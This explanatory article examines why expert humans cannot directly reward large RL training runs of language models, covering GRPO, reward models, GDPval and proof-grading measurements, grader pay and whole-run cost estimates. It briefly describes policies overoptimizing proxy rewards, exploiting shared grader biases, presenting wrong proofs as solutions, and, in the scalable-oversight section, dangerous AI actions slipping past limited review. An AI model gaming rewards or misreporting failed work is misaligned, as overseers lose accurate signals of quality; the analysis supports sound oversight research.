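# Why reinforcement learning at scale cannot be rewarded directly by human experts

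## How a training run uses rewards, and who can supply them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task numerically and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after first training the model to predict text. They also use it to produce reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long stretches of working before they answer.

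The *policy* is the model being trained. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, from the prompt to the final output. The *reward* is the number that a rollout earns, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. The reward comes without an explanation, so if an essay earns 4 out of 10, the score doesn't show which paragraph was weak, and the usual algorithms treat every word alike.

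A short program can compute the reward for a maths problem with a known answer. The best judge of a legal memo or a research plan is usually a person with years of training, who needs minutes or hours to read it properly. Whether such a person can supply the rewards depends on how many a training run uses and when it needs them.

### One training step

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and went on to train its reasoning model with it, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. A step begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy writes several outputs for each prompt, and these differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A grader of some kind then scores every output. For each prompt, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure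 of how widely the scores spread. The result is the output's *advantage*:

A = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make the words of outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those of outputs with a negative advantage less probable. For example, the policy might write four plans in response to a prompt asking for a plan to test a new blood-pressure drug, and an expert might score them out of 10, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.87.

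| Plan | Score | Score minus average | Advantage | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +1.60 | strong push towards it |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | none |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.53 | weak push away |
| D | 4 | −2 | −1.07 | stronger push away |

Plan B may be decent, but it contributes nothing because GRPO reinforces only responses that score above the group's average. The same calculation applies when a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one of four responses is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

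Under this formula, a uniformly generous expert does no harm, because adding two points to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. Two experts who split a group between them can do harm. Suppose a second expert, three points more generous than the first, grades plans C and D. The scores become 9, 6, 8 and 7, the average rises to 7.5, and the step now pushes the policy towards C and away from B, although either expert alone would rank B above C. Dividing by the spread also magnifies small differences. Four nearly identical plans with scores of 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9 produce the same advantages as four plans with scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4, so when the outputs are about equally good, the policy learns from inconsistencies in the grader's scoring.

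GRPO also limits changes to the policy in two ways. It stops pushing a word's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the policy generated the output, usually below 0.8 or above 1.2 times that value. It can also penalize the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy.

The groups are larger in practice than in the example. DeepSeek sampled 64 outputs per question for its maths model. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 it trained by reinforcement learning alone, it sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per update. Each update therefore needed 512 rewards, and the run had thousands of updates.

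### Why rewards have to keep up with the policy

At each point in a training run, the outputs that need rewards come from the current policy, so a panel of experts cannot grade them in advance. The panel could grade many outputs from the starting model before the run, but those grades become less useful as the policy improves. Once the policy routinely writes plans that score 8 or 9, it gains little from learning that a 6 is better than a 4.

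In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek tested how much it matters to train on samples from the current policy, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One version trained on correct solutions sampled once from the starting model, and the other on correct solutions sampled afresh from the current policy. The two performed similarly early on, while the policy still resembled the starting model, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better later.

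Freshness is a matter of degree. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, measured it by the number of updates a run makes on one batch of rollouts before sampling new ones. About four is common. When they raised the number to 1,024 and changed nothing else, one 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell from 47.3% to 41.8%. They attributed the drop to the limits GRPO places on changes in a word's probability. With the usual limits, more and more words fell outside the permitted range and stopped contributing. With looser limits, the model learned quickly and then collapsed, because the algorithm kept lowering the probability of the same low-scoring outputs. Once the policy would hardly ever have begun those outputs, further updates on their later words did damage. Tian and colleagues kept the loose limits but dropped any below-average output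 once one of its words had become thousands of times less probable than when it was written, and accuracy came to 48.0%. The modified method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and fell short on the largest (48.2% against 50.3%).

Their most informative comparison for human grading held the number of updates at 4,096 and varied how often the policy wrote new outputs. Four rounds of sampling gave 48.0%, two gave 46.1%, and a single round, with every output coming from the starting model, gave 45.7%. The single round, in which all the grading could be finished in advance, was only 2.3 points below four rounds. This is weaker support for frequent resampling than the usual account of GRPO would suggest. However, the result comes from maths problems graded by a program, and from a model that could already solve many of them. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on a competition maths test and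 ended at 77.9%, so outputs sampled only from its starting point would have included few good attempts to learn from. The sampling schedule also changes only when outputs are graded, not how many. Each of these runs used 4,096 × 32, or 131,072, groups of outputs, and every output needed a reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could save the graded outputs of one run and use them again. They took a finished run of a close relative of GRPO, went back to the same starting model, and replayed the same updates on the archived outputs with their recorded rewards. Accuracy rose briefly, then fell to almost nothing by step 100. They attribute the collapse to the subtraction of the average, which is harmless as long as the outputs come from the policy that the algorithm is updating. Once small numerical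 differences make the replayed policy diverge from the one that wrote the outputs, the subtracted term pushes the two further apart with each update.

Plain imitation worked far better. Sheng and colleagues trained the starting model to reproduce the archived outputs in order, both right and wrong, without rewards, and it followed the original learning curve to within about a percentage point. On three of their benchmarks, imitating only the last of the 1,000 batches was nearly enough. This method still depends on grading, because it copies a policy that rewards have already produced, and the last batch was worth imitating only because of the rewards on the other 999.

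### Verifiers, experts and learned graders

Rewards come from three sources. A *verifier* is a program that checks an output. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek required the answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and matched it against the known answer. For programming problems, it ran the code against a set of tests. Checks like these are fast and cheap, and they give the same result every time. They work for maths problems with definite answers, code with good tests, logic puzzles and any other task that someone has put into a form a program can check. They assess only what the check covers, so a right answer reached through faulty reasoning gets the full reward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on such rules alone and reported limited performance in writing and in answering open-ended questions.

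An *expert* can in principle supply rewards for any task in their field, including tasks that no program can check. The expert can score an output or make a *preference comparison*, judging which of two outputs is better. Time, price and consistency limit expert grading.

The remaining source is a *learned grader*, a model that stands in for the expert. It may be a *reward model*, which developers train on human judgments to predict the score a person would give, or a *model judge*, a general language model instructed to grade, often using a written list of criteria (a *rubric*). A learned grader can score open-ended work at roughly the speed of a verifier. In R1's later training, DeepSeek used verifiers for maths, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. But a learned grader's score is a *proxy reward*, a prediction of the judgment that matters, and a policy trained against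 it for long enough learns to raise the predicted score at the expense of actual quality (*overoptimization*).

Most reward models learn from comparisons, an approach that Christiano and colleagues brought to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, but a training run needs numbers. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the version in current use. It supposes that every output *i* has a hidden score r_i, and that a judge prefers *i* to *j* with a probability that depends only on the gap between the two scores:

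P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

With a gap of 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either output. With a gap of 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. To fit the reward model, developers take a language model, change its last layer so that it outputs a single number, and show it pairs of outputs that a person has already chosen between. The training loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred output one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training lowers the total loss over many thousands of pairs, which brings the scores closer to agreeing with the human choices.

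Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group average anyway, and DeepSeek cited this match as one of the method's advantages. However, the model cannot distinguish one expert who hesitates between two answers from two confident experts who disagree, because both produce a small gap.

Training with a reward model still requires fresh judgments, because the reward model learned from the outputs of an older policy. DeepSeek found that the old reward model might no longer be adequate for the current policy, and tried a second round, sampling new outputs, labelling them and training the reward model further with 10% of the older data mixed in. The policy improved markedly. A rule could do the labelling because the subject was maths, but for open-ended work the labels would have to come from people or another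 model.

### Too hard to judge, and too many to judge

Expert reward can fail because the expert can't tell whether an output is good, however long they study it, or because there are too many outputs to judge, even if the expert could judge any one of them well enough. Most writing on *scalable oversight*, the search for ways of supervising very capable AI, starts with the first problem. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models it as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Experts can't reward a training run directly mostly because of the second problem, the number of outputs.

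Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, states the second problem most clearly and argues that it is the more central of the two. He imagines an AI that takes many actions, each of which a person could understand after spending a great deal of time on it, though nobody can spend that time on all of them. The developer must therefore set a budget of human labour per action, far smaller than the budget of the whole project, and this limits how subtle a fault the overseer can catch. For actions of unlimited subtlety, the difference between the two budgets doesn't matter, because no budget is enough. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by one of these systems would survive a review that used the whole project's budget,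 and quite plausible that it would survive the review the developer can afford to give every action.

One reader objected that it is unclear what it means to understand a single action, since a left turn in a maze makes sense only as part of a route. The reply gave the example of an AI submitting a change to a codebase. The reviewer has to understand the relevant code, the tests and the purpose of the change, and may read the record of everything the AI did to produce it. To review the change or assign it a reward, the reviewer has to know how good it is, but not what the best possible solution would be.

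Ye and Benton (2026) make the same division in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They say the shortage arises when only a small group of people is qualified to judge, or when fully evaluating each output takes prohibitively long. In practice, whether outputs are too hard or too many to judge depends on the budget. If a proof takes a specialist three hours to check, an exam of fifty such proofs is manageable. In a training run that allows two minutes per output, the specialist can't check the proof, so for the purpose of giving rewards it is effectively the same as one no human could understand.

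Shlegeris distinguishes two forms of the shortage, one in throughput (the number of judgments that a budget buys) and one in latency (the delay before they arrive). The stale-rollout experiments with only four rounds of sampling suggest that a developer can tolerate a good deal of latency, so in principle experts could grade in four large batches. Using fewer rounds does not increase the number of judgments that the budget buys.

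On throughput, he suggests that training might come to need far fewer judgments. If larger models learn more from each reward, the best strategy for training very capable systems could be to buy far fewer labels and pay much more for each. He offers no measurements in the post and calls for careful research on the tradeoff between label quality and quantity. A commenter pointed to one experiment in which larger reinforcement learning models learned more from each sample, though in a setting with several interacting agents.

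## Measurements of expert grading: time, price and agreement

Whether a developer does better with many cheap judgments or a few careful ones depends partly on what a careful judgment costs. GDPval, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that OpenAI built to compare AI models with professionals at office work, provides unusually detailed figures on that cost. It tests finished models, so none of its grades became rewards, but its graders had to read open-ended work and decide how good it was, as they would to produce a reward.

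### Professional work in GDPval

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted. The recruits, who included attorneys, nurses, engineers and journalists, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished deliverable such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

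Other experts from the same occupations then graded AI models on 220 of the tasks. Each grader received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and wrote a detailed justification. The graders were not perfectly blind to the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

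An average comparison took over an hour. When graders saw a task for the first time, OpenAI's software recorded an average of 109 minutes. The professionals estimated that doing the task took 404 minutes, so grading it took about a quarter as long. At the median US wage for each occupation, the first grading cost $86 and the task $361. Patwardhan and colleagues note that these wages probably understate what people this experienced cost.

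Each model wrote three deliverables per task and three graders judged each one, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Grading one model would take about 2,000 expert hours at one hour per comparison, or about 3,600 at 109 minutes. The lower figure is close to a full working year for one person. The real total is probably between the two, because a grader who already knows a task's files can judge the next deliverable faster. This grading covers only 660 outputs, slightly more than the 512 used for a single update of R1-Zero.

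GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, finished a task about 90 times faster than the professional and at 1/474 of the cost, which works out to roughly 4.5 minutes and 76 cents. Expert grading therefore took 24 times as long as producing the output and cost more than 100 times as much.

The same imbalance appears when a professional uses the model at work. Suppose the professional lets GPT-5 try once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. GPT-5 beat the human deliverable 39% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review, and 246 for redoing the task (61% of the 404 minutes it takes from scratch). The total is 360 minutes, which makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as without the model, although GPT-5 alone is about ninety times as fast. With GPT-4o, an older model that won only 12.5% of comparisons,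 the professional would have finished sooner without it.

### From agreement to accuracy

OpenAI had several experts grade the same deliverable, so Patwardhan and colleagues could measure how much they agreed. They scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie paired with a win counts as half agreement. Agreement between two experts averaged 70.8%.

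An automated grader, a version of GPT-5 trained to compare deliverables the way an expert does, agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time.

These figures do not say how often a grader is right, but a simple model can connect the two. Suppose every comparison has two options, one of them truly better, and each expert picks the better one with probability q. If the experts' errors are independent, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

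agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement of 0.708 gives a q of 0.82, so a single expert picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which has probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 92%. A majority of five reaches 96%. But three first readings take nearly five and a half hours, not much less than the professional needed to do the task.

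In the same model, an automated grader that is right with probability g agrees with an expert with probability gq + (1 − g)(1 − q). Setting this equal to 0.657 gives a g of about 0.74. The grader is about eight points less accurate than the expert, but the gap in agreement is only five points because the expert's own mistakes shrink it.

The 82% depends heavily on the assumption that every comparison is equally hard. Suppose instead that one deliverable is plainly better in 42% of comparisons and every expert sees it, while in the other 58% the experts guess. Two experts would then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 71% of the total. But each expert would be right only 71% of the time, and taking the majority vote of three wouldn't help, because all three would be guessing on the hard comparisons. More generally, if errors are independent and experts do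 at least as well as a coin flip on every comparison, 70.8% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy between 71% and 82%.

Errors that experts share do more damage than independent ones. Suppose that in 10% of comparisons some feature, such as a polished layout over wrong figures, leads every expert to the same wrong choice. If overall agreement is 70.8%, the experts must agree less often on the remaining comparisons, and a single expert is right 72% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 80% of the time, and adding more graders cannot raise this above 90%.

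| How the experts err | One expert is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often on every comparison, independently | 82% | 92% |
| Never on 42% of comparisons, by guessing on the rest | 71% | 71% |
| All together on 10% of comparisons, independently on the rest | 72% | 80% |

All three rows produce the agreement that OpenAI measured, so the agreement figure alone can't show which row is closest to the truth. The difference matters for training because independent errors partly cancel out over many rewards, while a shared bias pushes the policy the same way every time, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

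Experts may also differ in taste, and then "right" has no clear meaning. If one lawyer wants a two-page memo and another wants every authority cited, neither is mistaken, and a majority vote of three shows only which taste is more common among the people hired. Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders often weighed structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. The two strongest models were also best at different things: Claude Opus 4.1 at formatting and layout, and GPT-5 at following instructions and calculating correctly. A grader's choice between a good-looking document and an accurate one depends partly on what the grader cares about.

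The agreement rate also depends on how one-sided the comparisons are. GPT-4o won so rarely that two graders who ignored the work and voted at random, choosing the human deliverable 87.5% of the time, would agree on 78% of comparisons (leaving ties aside). This probably partly explains why agreement was highest for the weakest models, though Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that weak outputs are easier to tell from human work. Statisticians usually correct for chance agreement with measures such as Cohen's kappa. Patwardhan and colleagues considered these less applicable to a score that allows ties, although weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered scores.

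The automated grader's systematic errors are the most worrying for a developer who wants to use it in place of experts. It agreed less with experts when it judged the more capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that language models favour their own outputs. A developer that used its own model to reward its next policy would also have a model grading the outputs of a related one. The grader also couldn't go online, could run only Python, rendered some fonts wrongly and handled sounds other than speech poorly, so OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. OpenAI released it as a cheaper and faster proxy for expert grading but still recommends human experts.

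### Mathematical proofs

Experts should agree more often about proofs than about memos, because the correctness of a proof leaves much less room for taste. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it in their own countries. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why in writing. About a tenth of the proofs were graded by two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time.

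Dekoninck and colleagues applied the same formula and put a single judge's error rate at 5%. The formula suits proofs better than office work. There are only two verdicts, and since 43% of the proofs were correct, judges who guessed would agree only about half the time. Most disagreements also arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because their standards differed. However, when both judges overlook the same error, the formula treats both verdicts as correct, so 5% is probably too low.

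Dekoninck and colleagues say judges can't reasonably spend hours on each problem, and they designed the grading around that limit. If all 13 judges had worked full time for the project's four weeks, they would have had about 22 minutes per verdict, and they probably had much less.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded grading time directly. Four undergraduates graded 864 proofs, with two labels for each proof and a third person to settle disagreements. This took about 90 hours, or a little over six minutes per proof and about three minutes per reading. The graders were not specialists. Unlike GDPval's graders, they could learn a problem once and then read many attempts at it, because the 864 proofs answered only 18 problems, with 48 attempts at each.

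Even at this pace of 100 hours per thousand proofs, people would have needed about 2,100 hours to label the 20,904 proofs that Yang and colleagues wanted to train a model that checks proofs. That was too slow, so they had three language models judge each proof five times in total, and kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts matched. People then checked up to about 2.5% of the proofs of each type, and discarded the whole type if they agreed with the models too rarely. The checking took under 100 hours. Of the 30 types, 18 passed, and in those the people agreed with the models' verdict 94.3% of the time on average.

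A model judge can also grade proofs cheaply. Dekoninck and colleagues paid about $118 to have GPT-5 grade 292 proofs, or about 40 cents each. A single pass matched the human label 89.3% of the time, about one point below the rate at which two human judges agreed. The GDPval grader fell five points short of human agreement.

### What makes grading slow

A GDPval comparison takes 109 minutes, about 36 times as long as the three minutes it takes to read a proof, partly because the material is longer. The reference solutions in Yang and colleagues' corpus run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to somewhat over 2,000, so a proof is usually a page or a few pages. A GDPval comparison involves at least two deliverables, each representing nearly seven hours of professional work.

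Graders also have to go through a task's reference files, because they can't tell whether a summary of a spreadsheet is right without knowing what the spreadsheet contains. About two-thirds of GDPval tasks came with at least one reference file. The average was around two, and a few tasks had more than thirty. The files included spreadsheets, engineering drawings, audio and video.

Much of this effort goes into understanding the prompt, which an expert has to do only once for all of its outputs. If preparing to grade a prompt takes *a* minutes and each output then takes *b*, grading *n* outputs takes a + nb minutes, or a/n + b per output. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of the 109 minutes went into the request and its files. Sixteen outputs for the same prompt would then take 80 + 16 × 29 = 544 minutes, or 34 minutes each. GRPO needs rewards for groups of outputs to the same prompt, so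 GDPval's time per comparison overstates the time per output in a well-organized grading session. But the expert would still spend about nine hours on one prompt, and *b* stays the same however large the group is.

The rest of *b* is mostly checking claims. In GDPval, models ignored the reference data, invented figures or got the arithmetic wrong, and a grader often has to redo a calculation to notice the error. In mathematics, a grader can stop at the first fatal gap in a wrong proof but has to read a correct one to the end. Models seldom admit failure, so they present nearly every wrong proof as a solution and leave the grader to find the error. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. The model said it couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of them, and 109 of those came from OpenAI's o3.

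Grading probably becomes harder as the policy improves. Experts can compare two deliverables in seconds when one has a missing file or an incoherent page, but when both are competent they have to read closely and are more likely to disagree. A developer who plans expert hours around the first week's grading speed may later get fewer and noisier judgments from the same hours.

Some of the time that these studies measured isn't strictly necessary for a reward, because GDPval's graders and Dekoninck and colleagues' judges also wrote justifications, and a training run needs only the verdict. Better tools can also save time. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a summary of possible flaws in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was told not to give a final verdict. The judges reported that they worked faster and caught more errors. The rate of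 agreement between o4-mini's own verdicts and the judges' did not change significantly, which Dekoninck and colleagues took as a sign that the summaries hadn't biased anyone. They still withheld the summaries in the experiments where o4-mini was choosing among proofs. A developer who used such summaries in training would face the same risk of bias, since the reward would depend partly on which flaws a model pointed out.

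### Pay for expert graders

AI companies hire most of these experts through intermediaries such as Mercor, Handshake and Surge AI. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) describes lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade models' answers under contract.

The published rates are mostly advertised ones. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives Mercor's top rates for several other fields. Mercor's average rate is $111 an hour according to Dagens PS's Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, though Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has put it at around $125. The last column below shows what 109 minutes, the time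 for a first GDPval grading, would cost at each rate.

| Expert | Hourly rate | Source | Cost of 109 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS | $727 |
| Dermatologist | up to $250 | Mint | $454 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS | $309 |
| Poet | up to $150 | Mint | $273 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS | $218 |
| Average Mercor expert | $111 | Dagens PS | $202 |
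| Median wage, GDPval occupations | about $47 | Patwardhan and colleagues | $86 |
| Video editor | up to $45 | Mint | $82 |

At Mercor's average rate, the GDPval comparisons for one model would cost about $220,000 to $400,000. The two student readings of each proof in Yang and colleagues' study would cost about $12, roughly thirty times what GPT-5 cost.

Most of these rates are the top of an advertised range, and they cover more than grading. Experts also write questions hard enough that a model gets them wrong and then correct its answers, and the dermatologist in Mint's article would be helping to develop a medical decision tool. Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, a listing open to many fields, offers $50 to $140. Pay for the same kind of work can vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's own count of advertisements up to December 2026, found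 platforms offering from $24 to $300 an hour in law, medicine and finance. Dagens PS reports an average of only $31 for AI trainers of all kinds.

Much about the price of a judgment isn't public. OpenAI says only that it compensated GDPval's experts well. The advertised rates are what the expert receives, and the AI company also pays the intermediary. Dagens PS puts Mercor's gross revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion in June and its payments to experts at over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If the two figures describe the same period, a rough guess is that clients pay about a third more than the experts earn. Neither figure shows how many minutes a client allows for each judgment.

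That allowance may be much shorter than GDPval's. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist on a contract for a leading AI lab, who withheld her name because she had signed confidentiality clauses. Soon after she began, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and contractors who overran received no pay for the assignment. One account can't establish how common this is. But a lab that sets a short time limit pays less for each reward and gets a less careful reading. GDPval's agreement rate came from people who could take more than an hour.

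The number of experts also limits how much grading can be done. Foody, who sells expert labor, claims that demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply. At the average rate, $4 million a day pays for about 36,000 hours of expert time, spread over every kind of work that Mercor's clients order. If all those hours went to grading at GDPval's pace, the experts could make just under 20,000 comparisons a day.

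Paying an expert also doesn't guarantee that the judgment is the expert's own. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to write their critiques, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors doing this.

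## Calculations from training reports: what grading a whole run would take

An hour of expert time is affordable for one output, but grading a whole training run would take an hour for every output the policy writes. Several developers of open models have published enough detail to calculate the total. Closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish these numbers. Their runs are probably larger, so the totals for open models are best read as lower estimates.

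### How many outputs need a reward

R1-Zero needed 512 rewards per step (one update of the policy), 16 for each of 32 questions. A 32-billion-parameter version of it needed the same number. According to the appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy generated 8,192 outputs at a time, and DeepSeek split these at random into 16 batches of 512 and used each batch once. R1-Zero ran for 10,400 steps, or 650 rounds of generation and about 5.3 million outputs.

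DeepSeek's figures are not quite consistent. At 32 questions per step, the run used 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek says is 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a pool of 208,000 questions, but DeepSeek lists only about 80,000 reasoning problems in R1's training data. If R1-Zero trained on that smaller pool and made 1.6 passes through it, it needed closer to 2 million rewards than 5.3 million.

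Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, used 256 prompts with 16 outputs each for *INTELLECT-3* (2025), so every step needed 4,096 rewards. A step took about 25 minutes. The whole project lasted two months, including an earlier supervised stage and side experiments, so at that pace the run had at most about 3,500 steps. The Allen Institute for AI trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 for an improved version. It stopped there because it ran out of computing power, and noted that performance had not yet levelled off.

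Research runs on smaller models use fewer outputs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 128 maths problems per step, with eight attempts at each, and the researchers used the version from step 460. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at 50–54% after about 150, so most of the gain came from the first 51,200 outputs. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a recipe for models that reason about images, used 1,232 steps with a batch of 128. If that 128 counts prompts and not outputs, the total is several times higher than the one below. Prime Intellect ran a small test that trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, using 122 steps of 512 outputs.

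| Run | Steps | Outputs per step | Outputs in total | Expert time at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | 2,660 person-years |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 460 | 1,024 | 471,000 | 236 person-years |
| *OpenMMReasoner* | 1,232 | at least 128 | at least 158,000 | at least 79 person-years |
| Web search test, *INTELLECT-3* | 122 | 512 | 62,000 | 31 person-years |

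A person-year here is 2,000 working hours.

Some developers are also raising the number of outputs per prompt. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, raised the number of outputs per prompt from 16 to 512, and found that it began improving again. Part of the reason is that a larger group is more likely to contain a correct attempt, and the model learns nothing from a group without one. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no correct attempt (0.99^16), and a group of 512 has a 0.6% chance. Larger groups also used the hardware better, nearly doubling output speed. This works because a program does the grading for almost nothing. If experts spent an hour grading each output, a single prompt would take 512 hours, about a quarter of a working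 year.

### A million outputs at an hour each

A run of 2,000 steps with 512 outputs per step is a reasonable middle case. It is a little shorter than the longer Olmo run and about a fifth as long as R1-Zero's.

2,000 × 512 = 1,024,000 outputs

The average comparison in GDPval takes slightly more than an hour. At one hour per output, grading the whole run would take 1,024,000 hours, or 512 person-years. At $100 an hour, somewhat below the average rate at Mercor, it would cost about $102 million.

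DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Training R1-Zero cost $202,000, the later training of R1 cost $82,000, and preparing the supervised data cost $10,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reprinted from *Nature*, gives the same total from the supplement to the peer-reviewed version, and adds that DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on the base model. The $294,000 covers only GPU-hours on the main runs, not salaries or the trial experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with other chips.

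Comparing $102 million with $294,000 understates the difference, because R1-Zero alone had five times as many outputs as the example. Cost per output is a fairer comparison. R1-Zero's training cost $202,000 for 5.3 million outputs, or 3.8 cents each, including generating the output, checking it and updating the policy. An hour of grading at $100 costs about 2,600 times as much, so 3.8 cents would buy 1.4 seconds of the expert's time.

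A rich laboratory could pay experts to grade one such run if it had a strong enough reason. Mercor's payments to experts would buy 36,000 hours of work a day. At that rate, the million hours of grading would take everyone on its platform four weeks and cost about a twentieth of Mercor's estimated yearly revenue. Finding the people would be harder if all the outputs belonged to one field, since most of those 36,000 hours come from people in other occupations.

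The larger difficulty is that laboratories do more than one run. Prime Intellect's two months included several side experiments to choose between training methods, and DeepSeek tried its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model before using the full-sized one. Each run needs fresh grades because its policy generates its own outputs. Computing costs also recur with each run, but at 3.8 cents an output, a laboratory can easily afford a failed experiment.

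### How long the run would wait

Suppose the laboratory has 512 experts and each reads one output per step. Every step then takes at least an hour, so 2,000 steps take at least 2,000 hours, a full working year. If the run finishes each step before starting the next, hiring more experts does not help, because each step has only 512 outputs to read.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide the time for a step of this kind into four parts:

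T_step = T_rollout + T_reward + T_update + T_sync

A training step consists of writing the outputs, scoring them, updating the policy, and copying the updated policy back to the machines that write. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took 198 hours, or about 69 seconds each. If experts took an hour to score the outputs, scoring would take up 98% of the step, and DeepSeek's 512 GPUs would be idle for most of that time. At $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs cost $1,024 an hour, so waiting an hour at each of 2,000 steps would cost about $2 million, even if DeepSeek could return the machines every evening. The computing for 2,000 of R1-Zero's actual steps cost about $39,000.

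Developers can shorten the wait considerably by having experts grade the outputs for several updates at once. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and used them for 16 updates, so the example run would need only 125 rounds of grading. With 8,192 experts each reading one output per round, the grading would take 125 hours, or just over three 40-hour weeks. The last update in each round would learn from outputs written 15 updates earlier, but DeepSeek's own runs worked despite this delay.

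Other developers overlap the stages, so the policy writes new outputs while the trainer is still using old ones. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a run spread over computers around the world, Prime Intellect trained on outputs from a policy two or more steps old, after checking in preliminary experiments that overlapping did not hurt the model. For the successor to INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect discarded outputs only when they were more than eight steps old. At 25 minutes a step, eight steps take 200 minutes, which is long enough for an expert to spend an hour on an output, or even the 109 minutes of a first GDPval reading, and return a grade that the trainer could still use.

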